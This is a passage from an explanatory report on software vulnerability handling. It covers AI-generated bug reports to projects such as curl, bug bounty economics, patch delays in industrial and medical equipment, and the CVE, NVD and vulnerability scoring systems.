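VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and treats this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. But attacks would also be rare if maintainers fixed flaws before attackers found them. VulnCheck's complaint about duplicates is stronger than its own figures suggest. It puts them at 4.4% of all candidates, but they make up 22.5% of the ledger's entries. Its complaint about transparency is also fair. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing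 Update*, objected in June that the public had to take the company's results on trust, and most ledger entries still don't name the project or describe the flaw.

### Sending reports straight to maintainers

On 8 October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects whose maintainers sign up. It sends maintainers an AI model's reports without human review, and these have no disclosure deadline unless Anthropic later validates them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) says the service is meant for teams that already keep up with reviewed reports of serious flaws. In a trial, professional testers checked 97 findings rated high or critical. They judged 85 fit to report, 11 real but already known or duplicated, and one invalid.

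The experience of curl, a tool for transferring data that runs in an estimated 30 billion installations, was less impressive. On 5 November its maintainers received an email from the scanner listing 45 vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's article says they had rejected 19 of the first 34 reports they published, confirmed six as low severity and not yet decided on nine. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the final count for all 45:

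| Maintainers' verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

Of the 45 reports, 41 described a real problem, but only five described a vulnerability. The one incorrect report recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. The scanner had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity, which helps explain why curl's results differ so much from the trial's. The project had also recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability.

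The same service had found one of curl's worst flaws in years. Anthropic reported it on 15 September, and the maintainers confirmed it within hours. When someone uploaded a file to a malicious server, curl could keep using memory it had released, which the server could then fill with its own code. The maintainers brought their next release forward by two weeks. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, thinks a successful attack would be very difficult, but a maintainer who ignored AI-generated reports would have missed the flaw.

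Invented reports, once a common complaint, had almost disappeared from curl's queue by spring 2026. The problem now is the number of accurate reports. Since 26 October the project has asked finders to post flaws of low and medium severity in public, where outsiders can help assess and fix them. It keeps only the more serious ones private. Stenberg accepts that attackers will get a little longer to use minor flaws, and says the team has no better way to cope. The policy seems sensible if the alternative is exhausted maintainers who miss a serious report.

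Other projects have been happier with the reports they received. According to *Anthropic выпустила ИИ-сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода* (2026), wolfSSL, which makes an encryption library, found only two false reports among 74 from the scanner. Five of the 74 received CVE identifiers, about 7%, which was no higher than curl's share. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL told Help Net Security that a working exploit makes a report especially useful because an engineer can verify it right away.

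The clearest success is Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Mozilla has paid engineers who know the code and can release an update themselves. Companies using Anthropic's tools on their own code also patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, about 100 a day, compared with 3 a day for the open-source reports. The flaws may not be comparable, but such a large gap suggests money and control over the code matter more than the quality of the reports. Suggested patches are of limited help. Stenberg found a few of them almost exactly right, but most repairs still needed a person to work through a long report and write the fix.

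### From a software library to a factory

A released fix still has to reach the machines that need it. The open-source library open62541 lets industrial equipment exchange data using OPC UA, a standard common in car factories and energy networks. In July 2026 its developers disclosed a serious flaw in how it checks arrays, which are grids of values that can have more than two dimensions.

The library multiplies an array's dimensions together to calculate how many values it should hold. If the result is too big for the space reserved for it, the computer drops the leading bits and keeps a smaller number. With 32 bits, for example, 65,536 × 65,537 comes out as 65,536 instead of about 4.3 billion. An attacker can use this false total to get past the check and make the program write to memory it shouldn't access.

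More than one team found the flaw. A message on Openwall credits Asher Davila and Malav Vyas with one report, and Anthropic's *ANT-2026-PJV7Z0AR · open62541* links a finding by the company's Mythos Preview model to the same CVE identifier. The model found the flaw by reading the code. The model, the outside firm and the maintainer all rated the flaw high severity, although the published record includes no working demonstration.

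The developers repaired three release lines, in versions 1.3.19, 1.4.18 and 1.5.6, so that users of an older line would not need a bigger upgrade. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65423* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, dates publication to 30 July. Debian's *CVE-2026-65423* lists three releases of Debian, a version of Linux, as vulnerable, all supplying 1.4.11. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-63559 open62541* (2026) records that Fedora, another version of Linux, opened a ticket on 31 July and closed it with a corrected package on 17 September, 49 days after publication.

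Fedora only had to rebuild and test a package. A company that makes factory controllers first has to work out which of its products contain the library, and in which version. Its engineers then add the fix to each product's software, test it on every hardware model and publish an update. The factory's owner may not know that the controller contains the library, and so may not realise that the original warning is relevant.

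The factory then tests the update on spare equipment, because a small change in timing can stop a production line. After that it waits for a maintenance window, a planned period when the machines are off. If a site has a window every T days and an update is ready at a random moment, the average wait is T / 2. Suppose the supplier takes 49 days, as Fedora did, and the factory tests for 30. With monthly windows, the fix goes in after about 94 days on average, which is already longer than a 90-day disclosure deadline. With one shutdown a year, the average is about 262 days and the worst case is 444.

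A single visit may not be enough to repair a system. Openwall's message describes another open62541 flaw that took two releases to fix. Version 1.4.17 closed one route of attack, and version 1.4.18 corrected the underlying mistake. A factory that used its annual shutdown to install 1.4.17 would have had to either shut down again or run with the flaw for a year.

Hospitals can seldom replace one library inside an infusion pump or a scanner, so they have to wait for the manufacturer's update. In the United States, a change made only to improve security generally doesn't need new FDA approval, but the manufacturer still has to show that the device works safely. Hospital staff then have to find each pump, which may be attached to a patient, and take it out of use. Ordinary computers can be just as hard to keep current. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed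 two months earlier, and it forced English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments.

### When nobody can install the fix

An operator who can't update can still use a mitigation, a measure that makes a flaw harder to exploit without removing it. For an earlier open62541 flaw, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-1301* recommended switching off the PubSub and JSON encoding features wherever a site didn't need them, and suggested filtering incoming messages at the network's edge.

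Switching off a feature protects only against flaws in that feature. The security company Aviatrix lists a flaw in PubSub that lets an attacker crash a system with a single malformed packet, and a site with PubSub off would avoid it. Switching off a feature probably wouldn't protect against the array flaw, because OPC UA equipment handles arrays in its ordinary traffic. Separating the control network from the office network and the internet protects against more kinds of flaw, including ones nobody has found yet, but it fails if an attacker gets in through a supplier's remote connection or an engineer's laptop.

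Mitigations need testing too. A filter that blocks malformed messages might also block an alarm, and cutting an infusion pump off from the network may force nurses to enter doses by hand. An operator with few chances to stop its machines for repairs should start with flaws that attackers are already using and that outsiders can reach. A severity score alone can't identify these flaws, because it doesn't account for how each site has connected its equipment.

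Some equipment will never get a fix because its supplier has closed or no longer supports it. The operator has to keep the mitigation in place until it can afford to replace the equipment, and check after every network change that the mitigation still works.

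## How bug bounties work

Many of the reports in these queues come from people who hope to be paid for them. A company that runs a bug bounty pays only for valid reports, whereas one that commissions a review pays for the reviewers' time whether or not they find anything. Commissioned reviewers also tell the company what they examined. A bug bounty doesn't provide that information, so a company that receives no reports can't tell whether its product is sound or nobody has looked.

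An organisation can also invite reports and pay nothing. curl now does this, and its disclosure policy says that the project never offers rewards.

### From the rules to the reward

A company first publishes rules that list the products in scope, the kinds of testing it allows and the size of the rewards. The rules often include a promise not to take legal action against people who follow them. Some AI companies also pay for reports about a model's behaviour, which need different rules. Setting the scope is harder for critical infrastructure than for a bank's website, where the bank can let strangers test a copy. A hospital can't let them attack a ventilator in use, and few bounty hunters own an industrial controller to practise on.

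*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), written by Google employees, describes how the company handles bug reports. Google publishes a table of maximum rewards, which depend on how sensitive the affected system is and what kind of attack the flaw allows. When a report arrives, Google's engineers rate its quality and the severity and impact of the flaw. Most reports give the product teams nothing to fix, while a few reveal several separate flaws. The engineers also link reports that have the same cause, because companies normally pay only the first person to report a flaw. Reviewers then set the reward, which they may raise for a good report or lower if the attack works only in limited conditions. In 2023 Google paid 632 people in 68 countries.

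*From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) examines 9,942 published reports from 316 programmes and gives preliminary evidence that reviewers can reach different verdicts on nearly identical reports. Finders with a better reputation did slightly better. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (Akgul et al., 2023) reports that hunters can't be sure what a finding will earn and that companies' responses often disappoint them.

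Platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd connect companies with hunters. A company can open its programme to everyone on the platform or invite only selected hunters, such as those who know its kind of software. Sridhar and Ng (2021) report in *Hacking for good* that public programmes on HackerOne attracted 3.5 times as many hunters as private ones but roughly ten times as many invalid reports. At that time, 79% of programmes were private. Most companies started with a private programme and opened it later if they were happy with the results and wanted more reports.

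### The arithmetic of a cheap report

A hunter has to weigh the likely reward against the hours of work. If the reward is R, the chance that the report is both valid and first is p, and the work takes h hours, the expected return per hour is

R × p / h

For example, if a bounty pays $5,000, a careful hunter who spends 40 hours on a report and has a 30% chance of success would earn an average of $37.50 an hour. Someone who spends one hour with an AI tool and has a 5% chance would average $250 an hour. The second person would match the careful hunter's hourly earnings with a success rate of only 0.75%, or about one valid report in 133.

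The company has to read all of these reports. It reads about 7 for each real flaw if 15% are valid, and 20 if 5% are. If each report takes two hours to check, staff spend about 13 hours per real flaw in the first case and 40 in the second. The sender spends none of that time, and so has little reason to check the report before submitting it.

A reader of the technology news site LWN suggested charging $10 per report and refunding it with a bonus if the report proved real. In the example above, this would cut the hasty sender's expected return from $250 to $240. The fee would deter only people with less than a 0.2% chance of success, although there may be many of them. Stenberg has resisted charging a fee at curl because international payments and disputed charges would create more work, and because it would turn away some people with genuine findings.

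Duplicate reports lower the hunter's return even when the work is good. If ten people find the same flaw and each is equally likely to report it first, a perfect report has only a 10% chance of earning anything. Sridhar and Ng point out that slow repairs make this worse, because hunters can keep finding a flaw until the company fixes it. In their data, the median programme took 52 days to resolve a report. Faster repairs would therefore reduce duplicates as well as benefit users.

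### Do bounties save money?

Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, compared three years of bounties for two web browsers. Google paid about $580,000 in 501 rewards for Chrome, or roughly $1,160 each, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 in 190 rewards for Firefox, or roughly $3,000 each. Reports made through the programmes accounted for 28% of the fixed vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's.

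According to SecurityWeek, the researchers estimated that bounties were between two and hundreds of times more cost-effective than hiring experts. That range is too wide to be much help in planning a budget, but each programme cost only about $190,000 a year, so bounties do seem more cost-effective for these two browsers. Part of the saving comes from unpaid work. Most recipients had earned only one reward, and hunting flaws in these browsers usually paid less than a full-time job.

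Estimates of what a bounty programme costs can also leave out the cost of reading reports. Sridhar and Ng cite a later estimate that an average public programme cost $85,000 a year and uncovered 156 flaws, or about $545 each. This excluded the platform's fees and the pay of the staff who sorted the reports. When most reports are wrong, those staff may well cost more than the rewards.

### Do higher rewards bring better reports?

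Sridhar and Ng used HackerOne's records from August 2014 to January 2020, covering more than 50,000 valid reports. They estimated a price elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2 for the median programme, so raising rewards by 10% brings in only 1% to 2% more valid reports. They conclude that hunters care a lot about experience, reputation or doing good, and that small companies can therefore benefit from bounties without paying much.

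Ng worked at HackerOne, which sells its services to such companies. A more important problem is that the data did not include severity. If a higher reward leads hunters to look for one dangerous flaw instead of three trivial ones, the number of reports will fall even though the company is better off.

Google's experience suggests that something like this happens. In July 2024 the company raised its maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the lowest tier unchanged. Wang and colleagues studied 957 flaws that 487 people reported in 2023 and 2024. After the change, the total number of flaws per month rose by about 37%, though the authors could not firmly attribute that increase to the rewards. The results were clearer for some valuable groups:

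| Group of flaws | Before, per month | After, per month | Change in flaws | Change in average reward paid | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.50 | 4.67 | +211% | +157% | 1.34 |
| High or critical severity | 9.88 | 15.33 | +55% | +230% | 0.24 |

For flaws in the most sensitive systems, the estimated elasticity was 7.24, but the estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.2 to 32.4. There was no significant change in two other Google programmes that kept their old rewards, so a general rise in bug hunting is a less likely explanation.

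The response for severe flaws as a whole was nearly as weak as the one Sridhar and Ng found. Higher rewards seem mainly to attract a few very good people. The number of newcomers each month hardly changed after July 2024, but a small group of them found far more flaws than earlier newcomers had. Existing participants also found more flaws in sensitive systems. Wang and colleagues suggest that professionals respond to pay, while people who happen to notice a flaw report it for other reasons. That would also explain why the hunters Akgul and colleagues surveyed rated rewards among their most important motives, even though the typical programme gains few extra reports by paying more.

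Some of Google's new hunters may have left other companies' programmes. If so, the software they previously examined now gets less attention, and the benefit to the public is smaller than the benefit to Google.

### Why reports dry up

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart et al., 2016) studied 35 public HackerOne programmes and found that each discovery reduced the chance of finding another bug by more than it raised the reward. For example, if the reward doubles while the chance of success falls to a quarter, the expected reward halves. Hunters therefore do better by moving to a newly launched programme.

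Sridhar and Ng also found that older programmes received fewer valid reports. All else being equal, a programme at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer a month than one at the 25th, a big difference given that the median programme received four. But they found no significant evidence that new programmes drew reports away from existing ones. They argue that Maillart and colleagues, who did find this, may have mixed up cause and effect, since companies might launch programmes because existing ones are doing well.

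When a company's bug bounty program starts receiving fewer reports, its products may have fewer flaws left, or hunters may have decided that the remaining flaws aren't worth the effort. To find out, the company could temporarily raise rewards or commission a review. Adding new products to the scope would also bring in more reports, but those wouldn't show whether the old products still have flaws.

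### Why curl stopped paying

curl started its bounty in April 2019. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, reports that it offered $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. A sponsor, the Internet Bug Bounty, paid the rewards for much of that time. The bounty led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost just over $100,000, which was very good value for software that runs almost everywhere.

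Then people began sending reports that AI tools had invented. One from May 2025 described an attack on a function that curl doesn't contain and included a faked record from a debugging tool. The maintainers asked senders to declare any use of AI, but people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. Banning senders didn't work well, because they could open new accounts. Stenberg complained that senders called every report critical, which the rewards encouraged. For someone spending an hour on a report with a 5% chance of success, the expected return is $25 if the reward is $500 and $500 if it is $10,000.

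The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026 and moved them from HackerOne to GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code. GitHub's reporting tools were unsuitable, so the project returned to HackerOne in March without bringing back the rewards (Stenberg, *curl security moves again*, 2026). The figures below come from Stenberg's posts *curl bug-bounty stats*, *The pressure* and *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). The monthly number for 2025 is an estimate based on his remark that reports were arriving twice as fast by May 2026.

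| Period | Rewards | Reports per month | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2024 | Yes | About 6 | Over 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | About 15 | Under 5% |
| Spring 2026 | No | Over 30 | 15–16% |

The bad reports to curl stopped after it ended its bounty payments, but the cause is unclear because the reporting site changed at the same time and AI models improved a great deal over those months. The rewards also can't fully explain curl's earlier trouble, since other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, had not seen a similar rise in reports in 2025.

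People will send curl good reports without being paid. By mid-November 2026 the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, almost as many as in the nearly seven years when it paid for them. A few of the 81 came from scans the project had asked for. When a report takes an hour instead of a week, public credit may be enough reward. This may not hold for less famous software, or for flaws that still take weeks of skilled work to find.

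The maintainers' workload grew even as the reports improved. At 30 reports a month with 15% valid, they had to write four or five security fixes and public notices a month, compared with about one before 2025, and handle many reports of ordinary bugs. Stenberg announced that the project would accept no vulnerability reports in July 2026, except from customers with paid support contracts, so that the maintainers could rest. A company with this many reports could hire more people. curl's maintainers asked the companies that use their software to pay for more developers, who would probably do more for its security now than another bounty.

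### Apple's cap and Google's publication rule

Apple still pays bounties, but it has limited the number of reports each researcher can have open. Sims writes in *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* that researchers who reach the limit must wait 30 days before filing again, unless Apple grants them a higher quota.

In 2026, Bynario, a seven-person security company, used ChatGPT to find more than 50 exploits in three weeks. It had reported eight to Apple the previous year. Bynario tried to report five of the new ones, but Apple's quota on reports initially blocked it. One of the five involved an old way of logging in to the Mac's screen-sharing feature. It let a person who had logged in to view the screen read protected files and then take complete control of the machine. Apple contacted Bynario after the delay.

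Apple needed to protect its reviewers, but a limit on open reports penalizes the people who find the most bugs. A dishonest sender can get around the limit by opening another account, as curl's maintainers discovered, but a company with a reputation to protect probably won't. Apple would do better to raise the limit automatically for people whose earlier reports were valid and to exempt any report that comes with a working demonstration.

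Google faces a similar flood of reports. Besides the fifteenfold rise in duplicates, the average report is now three times as long as it was in 2023, partly because AI agents write many of them. Google has responded by publishing more reports. It will automatically publish any that earn $10,000 or more if they were submitted to its main programme after 1 December 2026. It will wait at least 30 days after the fix and seven days after telling the finder about the reward. Finders can stay anonymous and suggest edits. The rule doesn't cover special events or grants that may involve unreleased products.

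Google hopes that people and AI agents will learn from good examples. That seems likely, and other companies' engineers may learn from them too. But the examples probably won't reduce duplicates much. Hunters send duplicates because they can't see that someone else has already reported a flaw, and Google will publish only flaws it has already fixed.

### Confidentiality

Some companies pay only if the finder keeps the flaw secret until the company agrees to publication. A finder who accepts such terms may later have to choose between collecting the reward and warning users about a flaw the company has not fixed. The company also escapes the pressure of a disclosure deadline.

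Coordinated disclosure normally requires finders to stay silent for a time, and companies that offer bounties don't have to ask for more. Google asks finders only for reasonable notice before they publish. The objection that companies can use bounties to bury flaws applies to terms that set no end date for the silence. A company could answer it by letting finders publish after 90 days, whether or not a fix exists. Researchers can't easily tell how often companies bury flaws this way, because they can usually study only the reports that companies choose to release.

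### Competition from exploit brokers

Exploit brokers buy working exploits, typically to resell to governments, and criminals buy them too. Sims puts the black-market value of Bynario's screen-sharing exploit at up to $200,000, about twice Google's new top reward. The median bounty in Sridhar and Ng's data was $367. These prices aren't directly comparable, because a broker wants an attack that works reliably and that nobody else knows about, while a company will often pay for a clear description of a flaw.

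Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, has suggested that some hunters compare the two markets. Stolen bank accounts are easy to turn into money, so a flaw in a bank's systems has more buyers. Consistent with this, Sridhar and Ng found that financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies in most other industries. But they acknowledge that banks may have better security, which would also lead to fewer valid reports.

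Companies probably can't outbid governments, but they don't need every finder to report to them. Bynario took its exploit to Apple despite the black-market price. Rediscovery also helps companies, because brokers pay for secrecy, and that secrecy is worth much less if AI tools let other people find half of all flaws within 90 days. Bounties will remain a weak defense against well-funded attackers who plan to use an exploit within a week, since they don't need it to stay secret for long.

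### Bounties and secure design

Katie Moussouris, a security researcher, argues that bounties are useful only to large companies. In her view, individual flaws are symptoms of problems in how a company builds software, and only large companies have the resources to trace those problems. Sridhar and Ng reply that larger companies should then receive fewer reports over time, but in their data larger companies receive slightly more. This is a poor test, because companies at the 75th and 25th percentiles of revenue differed by only 0.05 reports a month, and the number of reports a company receives is very weak evidence of what it learned from them.

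The browser study supports Moussouris's broader concern about design. Google and Mozilla spent almost the same amount on bounties, yet Firefox had far more critical flaws than Chrome. Finifter and colleagues attribute this to how the two browsers were built. Rewards helped both companies find individual flaws but did not make up for the difference in design.

Better design has limits too. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg estimates that using a programming language that prevents memory errors would most likely have avoided 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities confirmed in 2026, or about 17%. Rewriting a 30-year-old program would also introduce new mistakes. curl's developers are instead gradually replacing direct references to places in memory with identifiers that the program looks up each time. This makes curl slightly slower, but it guards against the kind of mistake behind the serious upload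 flaw that Anthropic reported in September.

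## Public catalogues and coordinating bodies

The CVE list gives each published vulnerability its own identifier, such as CVE-2014-0160 for Heartbleed, so that people who scan for a flaw, fix it or install the update know they mean the same one. Nicknames are less reliable because one name can cover more than one flaw, as PHP2Shell and Dirty Frag both do with two each. The identifier contains a year and a serial number. The serial number isn't a running total of published vulnerabilities, because organisations reserve numbers in advance and don't use them all. For example, one of the PHP2Shell flaws is CVE-2026-109618, although even a high forecast for 2026 is only about 70,000 records.

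### How a flaw gets an identifier

MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, has maintained the CVE list since 1999. It shares the work of assigning identifiers with numbering authorities, organisations that may issue them within an agreed scope. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) counts 502 of these authorities at the end of March. Many are vendors that cover their own products. Others are open-source projects, bounty platforms, researchers and national response teams.

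A finder requests a CVE identifier from the numbering authority whose scope fits best, usually the vendor. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give that authority the first opportunity to assign one. If the vendor isn't a numbering authority, the finder can ask an authority of last resort, such as MITRE or CISA.

The authority decides how many vulnerabilities, if any, the report describes. It considers whether each problem can be fixed separately. Under the rules, a chain like the one in the open62541 array flaw counts as one vulnerability, because the second failure happens only if the first does.

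The authority can reserve an identifier during an embargo so that the people preparing the fix can use it before the flaw is public. The published record describes the type of weakness, the vendor and the affected code. The authority can also reject an identifier, and a vendor that disagrees with a record can have it marked as disputed.

A vendor that assigns identifiers for its own products has a conflict of interest, because it can avoid embarrassment by deciding that a report doesn't describe a vulnerability. In 2023 critics started a separate list, !CVE, for flaws that vendors had refused to recognise. Under the current rules, an authority loses the first opportunity to assign an identifier if it accepts requests only on terms that would hinder publication, as some bounty agreements might.

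The rules define a vulnerability partly as conditions or behaviours that violate a stated or implied security policy. FLARE-AI defines an AI flaw similarly, but the rules cover only security, so a chatbot's wrong medical advice belongs in a separate AI flaw database.

### What the national database adds

NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which usually shows a new CVE record within an hour. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, staff then "enrich" some records by adding a standard weakness category, a severity score if there isn't one, and machine-readable names of affected products. A hospital with thousands of devices can automatically compare those names with its inventory.

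In April 2026, NIST stopped aiming to enrich every CVE record, after submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). It enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but the CVE list grew by 48,171 that year. NIST now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to be using, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in certain critical software. It moved its backlog from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled".

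Critical software includes some programs that control access to industrial equipment, but a component used only in private factories could fall outside all three groups. Its users can email NIST to request an entry, but they first have to know to look for one. CISA fills part of the gap by adding weakness types and product names to some records, according to heise online's *CVEs*.

NIST has also stopped routinely giving a second severity score when the numbering authority has supplied one. Readers lose a check on vendors that understate flaws in their own products, but NIST's scores had problems too. In August 2023 the NVD rated an old curl bug 9.8 out of 10. Daniel Stenberg objected that the bug wasn't a security problem and that curl had fixed it almost four years earlier. MITRE refused to reject the identifier, but the NVD cut the score to 3.3. The curl project became its own numbering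 authority a few months later.

### Three ways to rank flaws

FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains two scoring systems for vulnerabilities. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity, and the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to use it. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws that attackers have already used.

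| | CVSS | EPSS | KEV catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | A score from 0 to 10 | A probability from 0 to 1 | Listed or not listed |
| Based on | The flaw's technical properties | A statistical model trained on observed attacks | Evidence of actual attacks |
| Main gap | Whether anyone will attack | How much damage an attack would do | Attacks nobody has noticed or reported |

Take a flaw that an attacker can use over a network, without special conditions, a login or any action by a user. Suppose it lets the attacker read everything, change everything and stop the system, but doesn't extend to systems under separate control. In CVSS version 3.1, a high impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability has the value 0.56, so

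Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)^3] = 5.87

The second part of the score measures how easy the attack is:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The four values after 8.22 stand for network access, low complexity, no login and no user action. The total is 9.76, which CVSS rounds up to 9.8, a score in the "critical" band.

The basic CVSS score doesn't depend on who owns the system. If two power plants use the same faulty controller, both see a score of 9.8, even if one controller is connected to the internet and the other is on a separate network behind guarded doors. Operators can use optional settings to adjust the score for local conditions. For example, if an attacker would first have to get onto a neighbouring network, the value for network access falls from 0.85 to 0.62 and the score falls to 8.8. Public databases generally show the basic score, so the operator has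 to make the adjustment.

The formula also gives confidentiality, integrity and availability equal weight. A flaw that only lets a stranger crash a machine scores 7.5, the same as one that only leaks data, such as Heartbleed. A bank might fear the leak more, but in a plant, a crashed controller could stop a turbine, while leaked temperature readings may hardly matter. Even when an operator adjusts its local settings, CVSS doesn't estimate the chance of an attack or the cost of an outage, both of which the operator needs to judge risk.

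The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates daily the probability that someone will try to exploit each published flaw in the next 30 days. If a plant's software has 200 flaws with a probability of 1% each, attackers will on average try to exploit two of them somewhere in the world in that period, but they may never try them at this plant. The model is trained on attacks that sensors detect, so its estimates are probably less accurate for industrial equipment, which has few sensors around it, and for attacks by spies on a handful of targets.

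The KEV catalogue covers far fewer flaws but has much stronger evidence about them. Civilian federal agencies must fix listed flaws by a deadline. ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* (2026) reports that CISA added the two PHP flaws on 26 October and gave agencies until the 29th. By then the fix had been out for five days and Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks. An operator who waits for a KEV entry before patching leaves the flaw open until after others have been attacked.

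Many organisations are slow to fix flaws even when they are known to be exploited. GitLab's *What CISA’s new cyber strategy means for how you ship software* (2026) cites Verizon's finding that organisations took a median of 43 days to fully patch such a flaw, up from 32, and fully repaired only 26% of these flaws.

CERT/CC and CISA use a fourth method, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, which produces a decision about how quickly to act instead of a score. An analyst reaches that decision by answering questions about factors such as current attacks and the effect on essential services. This suits a plant better than a score that is the same for every site, but someone who knows the plant has to answer the questions.

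### The funding scare and the growing list

MITRE's contract to run the CVE programme was due to expire on 16 April 2025. The day before, news spread that the US government would let it lapse. Existing records would have stayed online, but MITRE might have had to stop assigning new identifiers. CISA extended the contract for 11 months just before it ran out.

Some members of the CVE programme's board responded by announcing a CVE Foundation that could run the list without depending on one government. In May 2025 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened the European Vulnerability Database. ENISA developed it in coordination with the CVE programme and did not intend it to replace the CVE list, but it gave Europe a public catalogue under its own control.

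The extension was due to end in March 2026. That month CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said the CVE programme was fully funded, and Pete Allor of the CVE Foundation reported that the money now came from CISA's core budget instead of a discretionary item. In April Lindsey Cerkovnik, who heads CISA's vulnerability coordination branch, told a conference that "Funding has never been an issue", according to Infosecurity Magazine. Her claim is hard to reconcile with the last-minute extension. The new arrangement looks safer, but the programme still depends on one agency's budget because CISA is its only sponsor.

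The catalogues' workload keeps growing. Jerry Gamblin of Cisco counted 48,171 new records in 2025 and 18,247 in 2026 by mid-April, 27.9% more than in the same period a year earlier. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 63,500. Gamblin forecast 70,135, and FIRST's mid-year forecast was roughly 66,000, according to GitLab.

The number of CVE records can rise without an increase in danger, because the programme has recruited more numbering authorities and some assign identifiers very freely. Since 2024 the Linux kernel's developers have assigned one to almost any repaired bug that might affect security. AI tools also find real vulnerabilities, and Cerkovnik wants companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI to take a larger part in the programme.

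### Coordinators and their powers

A catalogue doesn't persuade a silent vendor to answer. Coordinators do that work, mostly without any power to order a repair.

| Body | Main source of money | What it can do if a vendor won't act |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | US government | Publish the flaw |
| CISA | US government | Publish the flaw, and order civilian federal agencies to protect their own systems |
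| ENISA | EU budget | Help national teams coordinate and publish information |
| National response teams | Their own governments | Depends on national law |
| Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure | Donations, grants and volunteers' time | Publish the flaw and warn the owners of affected systems |

CERT/CC has coordinated disclosures since 1988. It belongs to Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre sponsored by the US defence department. Such centres must be objective and free of conflicts of interest, and generally may not compete with private companies (National Law Review, 2026), so vendors have some reason to trust them with secrets. In 2020 CERT/CC replaced its email-based process with VINCE, a website where finders, vendors and coordinators can discuss a case together.

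CISA pays for VINCE and uses it for its own disclosure programme. Analysts at Idaho National Laboratory do part of the programme's work, collecting reports, checking whether each flaw is new and putting the finder in touch with the vendor (Bean, 2026, *Insights into the CVD Process*). If a vendor doesn't respond or won't set a reasonable timetable, CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* allows publication as early as 45 days after the first attempt at contact, even if there is no fix. Since 2021 CISA has also been able to subpoena internet providers to identify the owners of vulnerable equipment in critical infrastructure, so that it can warn them.

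People who find a flaw may worry that a government will keep it secret and use it for spying if they report it. US agencies have a formal procedure for deciding which flaws to keep secret, and CISA takes part in it. But CISA says that flaws reported through its disclosure programme don't go through that procedure.

Each EU country must name a national response team to coordinate vulnerability disclosure. ENISA supports these teams, maintains the European vulnerability database and runs the platform where manufacturers file the reports that EU law now requires.

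Volunteers at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, founded in 2019, scan the internet for systems with a known flaw and email the owners or their internet providers. They also find new flaws. In April 2021 they reported several to Kaseya, whose software lets IT companies manage their customers' computers. Kaseya cooperated and had fixed some of them, but 87 days after the report a criminal group used one of the remaining flaws to lock the computers of up to 1,500 businesses. The volunteers scanned for exposed Kaseya servers and helped warn their owners. The number of exposed servers fell from more than 2,200 to under 140 in about two days, though Kaseya was also telling customers to switch them off. The institute could respond quickly because it had already built the scanner and a list of contacts.

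### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The US created the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to investigate why disasters happened, as air accident investigators do. None of the bodies above is set up to do this. The board's members came from government and industry, and it could not compel anyone to give evidence. In its first report, on a flaw in a widely used Java component known as Log4Shell, the board predicted that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented an intrusion into US officials' email and that the company's security culture was inadequate. Some members worked for Microsoft's competitors, which left the board's findings open to complaints of bias, but Microsoft cooperated and accepted its recommendations.

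The Department of Homeland Security dismissed every member of the Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025, along with the members of its other advisory committees. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against American telephone companies. The department had not appointed replacements by late 2025. Without such a board, the public account of a failure usually comes from the company responsible, or from security firms with products to sell.

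### Gold Eagle

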